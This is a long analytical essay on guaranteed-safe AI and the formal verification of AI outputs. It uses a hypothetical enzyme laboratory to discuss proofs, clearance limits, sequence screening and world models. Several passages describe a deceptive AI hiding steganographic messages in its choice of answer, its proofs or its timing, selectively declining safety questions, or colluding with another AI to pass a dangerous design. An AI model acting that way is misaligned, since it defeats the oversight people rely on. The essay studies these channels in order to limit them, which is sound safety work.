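The analogy is limited because a space agency is responsible for the whole mission, so somebody is working on the other 80%, while nobody may be working on what happens to a design file. The value of a narrow guarantee depends on whether other safeguards exist where the output goes, as they do when a regulator tests a new food enzyme before anyone may sell it. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who works on the approach, sees it as supplying a few layers in a "Swiss cheese" of imperfect protections, and concedes that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

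### Limits at the boundary

There is arguably a third option besides the two in the conclusion. Steam locomotives are complicated machines, as Worden notes, but they run on rails and very rarely leave them, so a locomotive's safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. Limiting what may leave the laboratory might similarly remove the need to model everywhere the output could go. For DNA synthesis, Steve Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, so that the verifier would never have to predict what a sequence does to a human body.

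This objection succeeds against the conclusion as worded, since a specification about sequences does not cover the open world. But the board has to know which sequences are harmless, and the verifier cannot prove this. The conclusion should therefore say that, unless the specification covers the outside world, a guarantee covers outside harms only when combined with a claim about the world that somebody else has to justify. People can justify such a claim for a sequence that biologists have studied for decades, but not yet for an enzyme system of unknown function.

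### The sceptics' case

Developers could instead extend the specification to the world outside, but several critics doubt that any guarantee would then be possible. Dickson points out that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot cause harm, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. He also argues that biologists are far from being able to simulate what a proof would require. One of the most advanced simulations of a cell in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm.

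Dickson's chatbot example is more relevant to outputs. A developer who wants to prove that a reply will not spread disinformation cannot know whether the recipient will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so cannot know whose minds to model. Even a true statement can mislead out of context. With more computing power, biologists could simulate more cells, but the laboratory still would not know who will open the drum.

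Worden reaches a similar view by considering the state of the social sciences. Physicists can say fairly precisely where a theory applies. For example, Newton's laws hold at speeds far below that of light. Theories of human behaviour have vague limits and predict poorly. A model could account for this uncertainty by using very broad probabilities, but it would then block more of the AI's proposals.

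Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, states the general objection in a line that Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance, including ignorance of kinds of event that nobody has thought of. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he treats safety in open worlds as a matter of control and continual redesign, in which engineers watch for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions they designed for. This approach would suit the enzyme if customers reported their near misses.

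Some of this criticism is aimed at claims that nobody made. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the original proposals included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower goal than proving arbitrary DNA harmless. Ammann similarly answers the sceptics that the approach is safety engineering for selected problems and promises neither complete safety nor a solution to every risk from AI. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, but with this one they are at least written down for others to audit.

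Ammann's answer is convincing about what happens inside a laboratory. It is less convincing about outputs, because a developer who understands the domain may not understand the customers who will use them. The method can extend outside the laboratory when the harm is specific and somebody can recognise it in the output, as with a known pathogen's DNA. It does not rebut the sceptics' argument about the effects of a new product on society at large.

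Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software but thinks that restricting AI to such work would be uncompetitive. Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved. That seems too optimistic. People may want an enzyme that cleans clothes and harms nobody, for example, but nobody knows how to state "harms nobody" formally.

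### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

The four-premise argument leaves open whether people could check an output by other means. Yudkowsky argues that they could not do so for the most important outputs. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people in most kinds of thinking, and about "pivotal" acts, which would stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His deliberately extreme example is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI.

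*AGI Ruin* argues that if people already knew how to perform a pivotal act, they would not need an AGI for it. The AGI's plan must therefore rely on something about the world that people do not know, even if it is only that this sequence of actions leads to the desired result. So people cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. An AI whose plans they could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use.

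His example is the design for an air conditioner, sent back to the thirteenth century. People then could read the design, and perhaps build from it, without understanding why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they had not discovered. An inspector can likewise see everything in a design without recognizing what it will do.

The claim is about what can be done in practice. Yudkowsky thinks that humanity could probably solve these problems if it had a century and unlimited retries, but that a bad enough mistake with a powerful AGI would leave nobody to try again.

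The argument does not apply to most bounded deployments. A better detergent enzyme, for example, would not stop anyone from building anything. Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which would exclude the equivalent of the air conditioner. But developers can rely on that limit only if they know their system is below it, which a proof about reactors does not establish.

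### Where checking is easier than producing

The weak step in Yudkowsky's reasoning is the inference that people cannot check what they could not have found. Paul Christiano rejects it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that a single act has to be decisive. AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing to safety research or by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and people could check such contributions one at a time.

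Formal proofs are the best case for this reply. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. A modern proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, because it tests each step against fixed rules, regardless of how clever or dishonest the proof's author is.

Some tasks are not much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) puts Sudoku at the easy end, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet is at the hard end, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for people in general would take years.

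Long-run effects, like those of the diet, can take years to check. If an enzyme causes lung disease after ten years of exposure, no study of exposed workers can reveal it in less than ten years. A test on animals or cells is faster, but relying on one means assuming that human lungs respond in the same way. Wei points out that research done in advance can make later checks easier, as an answer key does for an exam. Toxicologists could study one family of enzymes for a decade and then give the laboratory a quick test for new members of that family. The test would be of little use for new kinds of molecules, which are a large part of the reason for using a powerful AI.

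Training may widen this gap. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The laboratory can measure purity and activity in minutes and train its AI on thousands of results, but it cannot train the AI on lung disease that appears ten years later. The AI would therefore get steadily better at passing the tests without being similarly trained to avoid the harms they miss.

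Checking is also harder when an output may have been designed to deceive. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking is difficult because a check has to work for every possible input, whereas a producer needs only one good example. One reply in the discussion there is that a checker can ask for another program when it cannot settle the one it has. This is sound but, like overapproximation, it also rejects good outputs. Using a second AI as the checker may not help either, since Yudkowsky warns that two sufficiently advanced systems could agree to let a dangerous design through.

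Ammann suggests limiting the information a deceptive AI can convey through its choice of answer. The verifier could require a proof that a solution is the only one that meets the specification, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A looser rule would cap the information in the AI's choice. For example, picking one of 1,024 equally acceptable enzymes conveys 10 bits. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow a proof of uniqueness. Very little enzyme design probably would. The only correct answer can also be harmful in itself, for example if the question is whether a widely used cipher can be broken.

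The cipher example also shows that the two sides are addressing different questions. Christiano is mostly concerned with whether a piece of work is good, and Yudkowsky with what will happen once people use it. It is often much easier to check that a proof is valid or that a circuit multiplies correctly than to produce the proof or circuit. Yudkowsky's "no" is still too absolute, because people can foresee many of the consequences of a valid result. But he is right that checking an output is not the same as checking its effects, and Christiano's reply offers little reassurance about effects that take years to appear.

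### A limit on what a guarantee means

With these corrections, the four premises establish only that the guarantee gives no information about harm an output might cause outside the domain if neither the specification nor a well-justified limit at the boundary addresses it.

The argument requires only that harm is possible, so all four premises could be true of a laboratory whose products never hurt anyone. The premises therefore do not prove that bounded deployment is unsafe. They also give no reason to prefer AI without boundaries, which can send out the same enzymes, designs and findings, and lacks any guarantee about the vessels.

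## Specifications that check the output before it leaves

A company can test, change or withhold an AI system's output, whether a physical product or a file, until it is released. An output specification is a rule that applies before release. It may require a proof about the output itself, set a limit based on studies of what happens to such outputs after release, or restrict how much information the AI system can put into its answer.

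### Proofs that travel with a product

Software is the easiest product to prove things about, because the customer can receive exactly what the proof describes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that programmers build into their own products. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

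The project started from the fuzz tests run by Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test feeds a library enormous numbers of random or altered inputs through a chosen entry point to see whether any of them cause a crash. Anthropic restated the expected result of each test as a theorem about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq checked it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem is that no input under 64 megabytes can make the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. The proof covers all of these inputs, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

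The theorem has conditions, and a user can break most of them without noticing:

| Condition | How a user might break it | Can the user restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB | By opening a long video | Yes, by rejecting larger files |
| The program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time | By using the library in a server that handles many requests at once | Sometimes, by giving each request its own process |
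| The program is the version compiled for RISC-V processors | By running it on an ordinary laptop | No, this takes a new proof |
| The program is one self-contained file | By loading parts of it from elsewhere | Yes, by building it the same way |
| Linux behaves as the model assumes, with a fixed amount of memory | By using another operating system | In part |
| Data enter through the tested entry point | By calling functions that the test never reaches | Only by calling the library as the test does |

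A theorem that a program will not crash under certain conditions is still true when one of those conditions fails, but it no longer applies to the user's program. A library proven to handle every file under 64 MB may well handle one of 65 MB, but the user has no proof that it will and gets no warning. Where possible, the remedy is to turn the condition into a check, such as a line of code that rejects any file of 64 MB or more, much as the hatch in the example laboratory rejects any batch of sugar that the world model leaves out.

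The condition about processors matters a lot today. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V, though harder to model. Zellic and V12 have now published a proof that covers the complete run of an x86 program under Linux. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used machine code for a third processor family, AArch64, to prove security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal. The processor condition will probably matter less as such work spreads. The condition about how customers call a library is harder to remove, because it depends on programs that nobody has written yet.

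The laboratory could attach a similar proof to a recipe, showing, for instance, that the mixture never overheats in tanks of up to 10,000 litres. The proof would not cover a 50,000-litre tank, just as the earlier proof did not cover the programmer's oversized file, but nothing would stop a licensee with a tank that size from starting the process.

Customers also need a reason to believe the proof. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that a proof's value depends on how wide a range of people are willing to act on it. A regulator might want to accept a manufacturer's safety case, or one team might want to build on another's verified component. Since neither produced the proof, both need good reason to think it is about the system they are dealing with. The thesis treats this as an open problem.

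Recipients can check a proof by rerunning the proof checker. Chaudhuri and colleagues produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A sceptic has to read only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total. That is still several hundred pages, and a mistake in them could make the whole proof irrelevant. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that AI has made proofs easier to produce.

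The Ethereum Foundation did what a careful recipient does when it reviewed published proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement of those proofs listed some routine assumptions, such as the correctness of the proof checker's core, and less usual ones, such as the consistency of the system's memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. The reviewers then went through the code to catalogue what the proofs assume and what they establish. This is worth doing because Lean, the proof language, accepts without proof any statement that its user marks as an axiom.

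It can be harder to confirm that the product matches the proof. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof, with no hidden defects or backdoors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system. This works well for a file, because a customer can compute its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the hash of the file in the proof. A drum of enzyme has no hash, so the customer has to test a sample, inspect the seal and read the batch record, which provide useful evidence but not proof.

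Software users can also mistakenly assume that a proof applies to the version they run. Claude patched bugs in some of the 123 libraries, and a proof about a patched library does not apply to the unpatched copies still in use. Anthropic is publishing only the proofs that needed no changes to the code, along with specifications for the programs it could not prove, so outsiders can check only part of the work.

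A proof has an advantage over a test when an output is copied many times and small risks add up. If a program provably can't crash under stated conditions, no copy of it can crash under those conditions, as long as the proof's model of the computer is right.

A proof doesn't protect against harms that its theorem leaves out. A decompression library proven never to crash will still unpack malware. Likewise, a correct proof that CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable would not have protected the ozone layer. To find out which properties matter, someone has to study what happens after the output leaves the system.

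### Radiological clearance

Nuclear regulators have a well-developed way to check material before releasing it, though this is only an analogy for checking AI outputs. Dismantling a nuclear power station produces thousands of tonnes of concrete and steel, most of it barely radioactive. When a regulator grants clearance, the material leaves regulatory control for good, and its new owner may recycle it, build with it or bury it.

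The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) derives its clearance limits by working backwards from a dose of about 10 microsieverts (µSv) a year to a member of the public. The sievert measures radiation by its likely effect on health, and the average person receives about 2,400 µSv a year from natural sources. Experts had judged a few tens of microsieverts a year to be trivial, but they chose a lower figure to leave some room in case one person comes into contact with several released materials, each within its own limit. A specification for one factory would usually ignore this combined effect.

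The next step is to model how people might come into contact with the material. Someone might work on a landfill site, melt scrap in a foundry, live in a house made with recycled rubble or drink from a well near a dump. For each case, modellers calculate the yearly dose if the material contained one becquerel per gram (Bq/g) of a particular radionuclide, or radioactive kind of atom. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The case with the highest dose then sets the limit:

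limit in Bq/g = 10 µSv ÷ (yearly dose in µSv from material with 1 Bq/g).

Take caesium-137, a common product of nuclear fission. A person standing on a wide area of material with 1 Bq/g receives roughly 0.1 µSv an hour. Suppose that a worker spends 1,800 hours a year on a site where released rubble makes up half the ground. The yearly dose is then

0.1 × 1,800 × 0.5 = 90 µSv,

and the limit is 10/90, or about 0.11 Bq/g. The IAEA's value is 0.1 Bq/g. The working conditions here are invented, and the agency's modellers considered many more cases. They also rounded each result to a power of ten, so the calculated dose at the limit can be about three times higher or lower than 10 µSv. A second calculation uses pessimistic assumptions about unlikely situations, in which the dose must stay below 1,000 µSv a year.

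The limits differ greatly between radionuclides because people's exposure to them differs:

| Radionuclide | Clearance limit (Bq/g) | A property that affects the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 100 | Its radiation is too weak to get through skin |
| Strontium-90 | 1 | It is dangerous mainly when people swallow or inhale it |
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 | It leads to gamma rays that reach people nearby |
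| Iodine-129 | 0.01 | It lasts for millions of years and moves easily in groundwater |

For mixtures, the inspector divides the concentration of each radionuclide by its limit and adds the results. The material passes if

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1.

Rubble with 0.05 Bq/g of caesium-137 and 0.4 Bq/g of strontium-90 scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it may leave. This rule works because doses from different radionuclides add up. No comparable rule exists for training data. Clarke and colleagues found that harmless-looking examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones.

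The inspector at the gate needs a detector and a table of limits, but doesn't need to know where the rubble is going. Nearly all the difficult work went into the table, which every site can use. A downstream study therefore costs much less than it would if each factory had to do its own.

The table's reliability depends on the list of cases behind it. If builders found a new use for rubble that brought people into closer contact with it, a load could meet the limit and still give somebody more than 10 µSv a year. The limits also do not apply to food or drinking water, which need separate ones. A limit per gram also depends on an assumption about the total amount of material. For amounts up to about a tonne, the IAEA allows users to handle material with 10 Bq/g of caesium-137, a hundred times the clearance limit for bulk material, without regulatory control, because a small amount cannot cover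 a building site. The method is not an overapproximation either, since the main calculation uses realistic cases and the pessimistic one allows a dose a hundred times higher.

Radiation also suits this method unusually well. A single unit, the sievert, covers many kinds of exposure, and scientists have studied radiation's effects for more than a century. Caesium-137 does not multiply, and half of it decays every 30 years. A design file, by contrast, has no equivalent of a concentration, and people can copy it.

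A drum of enzyme is a better candidate for such a specification. In 1969, doctors reported lung disease in detergent workers who had inhaled enzyme dust, and manufacturers later enclosed their enzymes in granules. The laboratory could set a limit on fine dust in the drum by working backwards from the amount of airborne enzyme that makes people ill and the amount of dust a worker raises when opening a drum. But safety experts could learn the dangerous level only after workers had fallen ill. For a new enzyme, the laboratory would have to use the figure for a similar one or allow a wide safety margin.

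### Screening genetic sequences

The same problem is harder for an AI system that designs biological molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that decides which genetic sequences are safe to make. Its specification is to reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The system would have to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

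The system would examine only the sequence, but the specification refers to what people might later do with that sequence. Before a verifier can apply the specification at the boundary, someone has to translate it into a property of the sequence, as the IAEA translated a yearly radiation dose into becquerels per gram.

Dickson doubts that this is possible, because predicting a virus's virulence (how much harm it does to its host) would require simulating an entire body. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points to the test for cell entry, which compares viral proteins with those on human cells one pair at a time. Ruling out infection doesn't require a full simulation, though predicting how many times a patient will cough might. Each comparison covers only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 kinds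 of surface protein, there would be 50,000 small problems to solve instead of one covering trillions of cells.

Let H be the set of sequences that would cause a certain kind of harm, and B the set that the test blocks. The test is a sound overapproximation if every member of H is also in B. Sequences in B but not in H are false positives. For the cell-entry test, these include sequences for some gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells.

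Ammann proposes a further step to reduce this drawback. For each protein that might help something enter a cell, researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises it. A synthesis company would refuse only the fragments for which no such antibody can exist. Hospitals could make antibodies against the remaining proteins when needed, and a monitoring network would look for those proteins in the environment. Ammann concedes that this is beyond current capabilities. It would also change the guarantee, because safety would then depend on hospitals and monitoring stations doing their jobs after the sequence was released.

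The basic test is a good answer to Dickson on the narrow question of whether a virus can infect people, provided the model includes every way a virus can enter human cells. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that left sugars out would not be an overapproximation. The calculations must also be right for each pair of molecules, or err only toward blocking too much.

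However, the reply does not cover harms that can occur without anything entering a human cell. Some toxins act from outside the cell, and enzyme dust can cause an allergic reaction in the lungs. An enzyme that is harmless to touch might help make a poisonous chemical, and a virus that attacks wheat could cause a famine. The H for which the test is sound excludes allergy, toxicity and crop disease. This omission matters because Dalrymple and colleagues' specification explicitly mentions toxic chemicals as well as pathogens.

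Screeners could add a test for each additional kind of harm, but they would have to know how that harm occurs. They could also block any protein that might bind to any human protein. That would cover many more harms, but it would also rule out a large share of modern medicines, including antibodies, which work by binding. The example laboratory would learn little from the cell-entry test, since the main worry about its enzyme is that workers will inhale it as dust.

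### Limiting how much an answer can convey

Screening is less reliable if the AI system may be trying to get something past the screen. Suppose the laboratory's AI has found 1,024 enzymes that meet the specification equally well. It could number them and recommend number 613 as a signal to anyone who knows the numbering, such as another AI system that reads the company's catalogue. All 1,024 enzymes pass every test, so the dispatch desk would find nothing wrong with number 613. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

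The desk can't detect such a message by examining the enzyme, but it can limit how long the message is. If the AI chooses answer i with probability pᵢ, its choice conveys on average

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits of information. With n possible answers, H is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all the answers are equally likely. For 1,024 enzymes that is 10 bits, since 1,024 = 2¹⁰. (The option of giving no answer adds about a thousandth of a bit.) Noninterference would require zero bits, so a limit of this kind is a weaker version of it that still lets the AI be useful.

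With the uniqueness proofs in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI can only give the one correct answer or decline, so H is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Ammann's looser rule caps H directly.

A limit on each answer is not enough, because bits add up. At 10 bits each, 100 recommendations could convey 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message in ordinary computer text. Even if each question had only one possible answer, the AI could convey the same amount over 1,000 questions by choosing which to answer and which to decline. The company therefore needs to limit the total number of bits over the whole period in which it uses the AI. It also has to close other channels, such as timing. If the AI could choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply, its choice would convey another 10 bits, so the desk should release answers on a fixed schedule.

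The proof itself is a much larger channel. There are usually many ways to prove the same theorem, and the AI chooses one. If it had one either-or choice per line, it could hide more than 800,000 characters, about the length of a long novel, in a proof as long as Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines. That makes it risky to send proofs along with products. The company could destroy the proof after the verifier checks it, but customers would then have to take the verifier's word for the result. A trusted program could rewrite the proof in a standard form to remove some of the AI's choices. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm a claim without seeing the evidence, as a way to protect private information. They might also reduce this problem, if the AI did not control how the company produced them.

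When a design problem has many acceptable answers, a tie-breaking rule can select one. The company could require the acceptable enzyme whose sequence comes first alphabetically. But the AI would then have to prove that no earlier sequence is acceptable, and a protein with 300 building blocks of 20 kinds has 20³⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 391 digits. It would take less computation for the AI to submit a long list of enzymes and for the desk to pick one at random. The AI would then no longer control which enzyme leaves, although it would still decide what goes on the list.

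A tight limit on information does not make an output's effects small. The count of bits measures how much freedom the AI had in choosing its answer. It does not measure how much people learn. If an enzyme with 300 building blocks is the only solution to a problem, a chemist with no idea of the solution could learn up to

300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,297 bits

from it, even though the AI's choice conveyed at most one. Most of that information was already implicit in the question, and the people who asked it may not have known what they were asking for.

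The count also doesn't measure what people do with the answer. In the notation for the closed laboratory, the outside world changes according to Zₜ₊₁ = h(Zₜ, Yₜ). If Y can only be 0 or 1, there are two possible next states, but the limit on Y doesn't restrict how much they differ. A dam operator who asks whether it is safe to fill a reservoir needs only one bit, but a town's safety may depend on it. A proof that the answer is correct would help only to the extent that the model of the dam is accurate.

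Prices can also do harm while carrying little information. A grid operator that chooses among 1,024 price levels every five minutes conveys at most 10 bits each time and can still destabilise its market. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices high with no channel except the prices themselves. Rounding prices more coarsely would reduce the information in them, but two sellers need very little information to avoid undercutting each other.

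Declining to answer also has effects. Suppose engineers give an AI 1,000 questions about possible faults in a chemical plant, and it declines the ten whose answers would have led them to shut the plant down. Every answer it gives is correct and unique, and the engineers may assume the ten unanswered questions were too hard.

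## Specifications that cover what happens after the output leaves

An outcome specification can directly require that the people who open a drum of enzyme stay healthy. For the example laboratory, the requirement might be that, with a probability of at least 99%, no worker at a customer's factory develops lung disease because of the enzyme within ten years of delivery.

To check that sentence, a verifier needs a model of how the world responds to the enzyme and a definition of harm, here lung disease. The words "because of" require a baseline, a course of events to compare with what actually happens. "Within ten years" sets a time horizon. "At a customer's factory" is a rule for when to stop tracing consequences, and it excludes lorry drivers, people who wear clothes washed with the enzyme and a competitor whose business the enzyme ruins.

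### A model of how the world responds

In the notation for the closed laboratory, the missing model is h, the rule by which the outside world responds to each output. Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA proposed assembling such models from parts, using a common language in which experts could describe "all the causal pathways" to harm and connect models from different fields. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine project changes the course of an epidemic. For the enzyme, a model of how much dust rises from an open drum could feed into a model of how much a worker inhales, which could feed into a model of the lungs.

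Errors add up along such a chain. If each of the three models is wrong with probability at most 5%, all three are right with probability at least 85%. Omitting a pathway is more serious, because bounds like this don't cover it. For example, three excellent models could trace the enzyme into a worker's lungs but omit the river that receives the factory's waste water.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 5 uses no particular model, and the verifier proves that the specification holds in every possible world. An outcome specification for the enzyme cannot reach that level, because the enzyme is poisonous in some possible worlds. Ruling out those worlds requires evidence about human lungs.

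In the customer's factory, engineers could model the ventilation in detail and the workers nondeterministically, so that a worker might wear a mask or leave it off, and might open a drum carefully or drop it. The verifier would have to show that workers stay healthy in every case, which is possible if the enzyme sheds very little dust. The modellers still have to exclude some behaviour, such as grinding the enzyme and spraying it, so the guarantee covers only customers who avoid that behaviour.

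Ammann's 2026 thesis is more cautious about models of nature and society. It treats epidemics, ecosystems and economies as a separate frontier, where the aim is to make scientific models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify autonomous systems. Because the causes are often uncertain, verification there might have to establish consistency instead of correctness, and a consistent model of an economy can still be wrong about how a cheap enzyme affects competitors.

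### The Open Agency Architecture

An earlier plan relied on a much wider model. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed training a world model good enough to plan an end to the "acute risk period", in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. People would have to understand the model as well as they understand existing science. AI services would help people express what they want in the model's formal language, and other AI systems would use the model and those stated preferences to plan.

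Few outputs would fall outside a model that wide, but nobody can write down everything people value. The plan therefore relies on a "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It supposes that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely if a limited set of features, which people can understand, all stay near zero, and that available technology can keep them there. *Safety First*, an explanation of the hypothesis, points out that safety requires only the absence of actively harmful outcomes, which may be easier to specify than everything people want. Davidad compares such prohibitions to laws, which have reduced the worst behaviour by defining it more and more formally.

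*«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* describes the leading candidates for these prohibitions, which concern the membranes that separate a living thing from its surroundings. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple thinks such rules could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body. Such a rule would cover enzyme dust that enters a worker's lungs, though it would need a threshold, since people also inhale pollen and perfume. It probably would not cover a price that ruins a competitor.

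Critics have doubted that any finite list of prohibitions could be enough, or that anyone could build and run a sufficient model with realistic computing power. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* asked how the plan would let AI systems write software that people run or design objects that factories make. Even with a wide model, these ordinary outputs are hard to verify because the verifier has to consider everything people might do with them. Dalrymple added a note in March 2024 that the ARIA thesis had largely superseded the draft.

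### World models written by language models

No team could write such a wide model by hand, so Dalrymple wanted AI services to draft it and people to review it. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) measured how good such drafts are in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, short descriptions of situations. Each language model had to write a formal model of the people or machines involved, their options, the possible results and what each participant could observe.

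Nine of the situations were simple games for which the researchers had written reference models. Of 135 drafts, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Most of the language models' errors were additions. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids the instructions had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states.

In open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out, reproducing 21% to 38% of the structure the researchers expected. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 72%, but more than half of what it wrote had no counterpart in the reference. By a rough count across eleven situations, the drafts included about half the participants they should have.

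For a safety proof, leaving something out of the model is usually a worse mistake than including too much. An extra possibility tends to make the verifier reject something harmless, whereas the verifier cannot detect harm to a person the model omits. If a model of the customer's factory includes a machine operator but not the cleaner who empties the dust filters, the verifier might prove that nobody inhales the dust even if the cleaner does. Djaffal and colleagues warn that a missing stakeholder changes the safety measure itself, and that a correct planner cannot compensate for the omission.

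The consequences in the drafts also varied with irrelevant details. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager. With one location in the description, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which punishment could follow the evidence in two steps. When only the location changed, it wrote a chain of 16 states. An automatic checklist did little to find structural errors, since it passed all 135 drafts of the games.

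The benchmark is small, and an open-ended situation may have several reasonable models. People have also not yet checked the results on meaning. The main results cover first drafts, which human experts could correct. But an expert will find it easier to delete an invented bid than to notice that a cleaner is missing.

### Harm, and a competitor who is a year behind

Even a perfect model of the factory would not settle which of its outcomes count as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend as a starting point. Each outcome o has a utility u(o), a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person concerned. The default utility d represents what that person could normally expect. An action x harms the person if it meets two conditions:

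1. u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
2. There is an alternative action x′ such that taking x instead of x′ caused o instead of some better outcome o′.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. In one of the paper's examples, a golfer does a friend no harm by not giving the friend a set of clubs, but may harm a caddy who has received a new set every season by not giving one this time. Similarly, a laboratory may harm people if it suddenly stops supplying a hospital, but not if it never supplied the hospital at all. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default d. They expect people to disagree about it and want the definition to make the disagreement explicit.

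The second condition depends on what "caused" means. A simple test is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues reject this test because of cases like a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so by this test the heart attack did him no harm. Their definition lets an analyst hold some facts fixed, such as that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

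The same problem arises if a competitor would have released the laboratory's enzyme a year later. Let L mean that the laboratory's enzyme makes a certain worker ill, and C that the competitor has an identical product ready. Let K mean that the competitor's enzyme makes the worker ill, and I that the worker is ill by the end of the period. Then

K = C and not L

I = L or K.

In fact L is true, so K is false and the worker is ill. If L had been false, K would have been true and the worker would still have become ill, so by the simple test the laboratory did not harm the worker. But if the analyst keeps K false and makes L false too, the worker stays well, so the laboratory did harm the worker on Beckers and colleagues' definition.

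Both ARIA theses suggest a specification that is closer to the simple test. Ammann would cap the chance of harm, judged against a "do-nothing counterfactual". The 2024 version counts only cases in which the person would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. For the enzyme and a limit δ, that means

P(ill if the laboratory sells, and well if it does not) ≤ δ.

Suppose that each year of handling the enzyme adds 0.2 percentage points to a worker's chance of lung disease. After ten years the chance is 2%. If nobody else would have sold the enzyme, the whole 2% counts against the laboratory. If the competitor would have released it a year later, the same workers would have handled it for nine years and had a 1.8% chance of disease, so only 0.2% counts. For every 1,000 workers, the expected results are:

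| | No competitor | Competitor a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who fall ill | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, workers who would have stayed well if the laboratory had done nothing | 20 | 2 |
| Of these, workers whom the laboratory harmed, holding fixed that the competitor's enzyme made nobody ill | 20 | 20 |
| Does the enzyme meet a limit of 1% relative to doing nothing? | No | Yes |

Some workers would develop lung disease even without the enzyme, and a do-nothing baseline avoids holding the laboratory responsible for those cases. But if each of two companies can show that the other would have sold the enzyme within a year, both products pass the comparison even though 20 workers in every 1,000 still fall ill.

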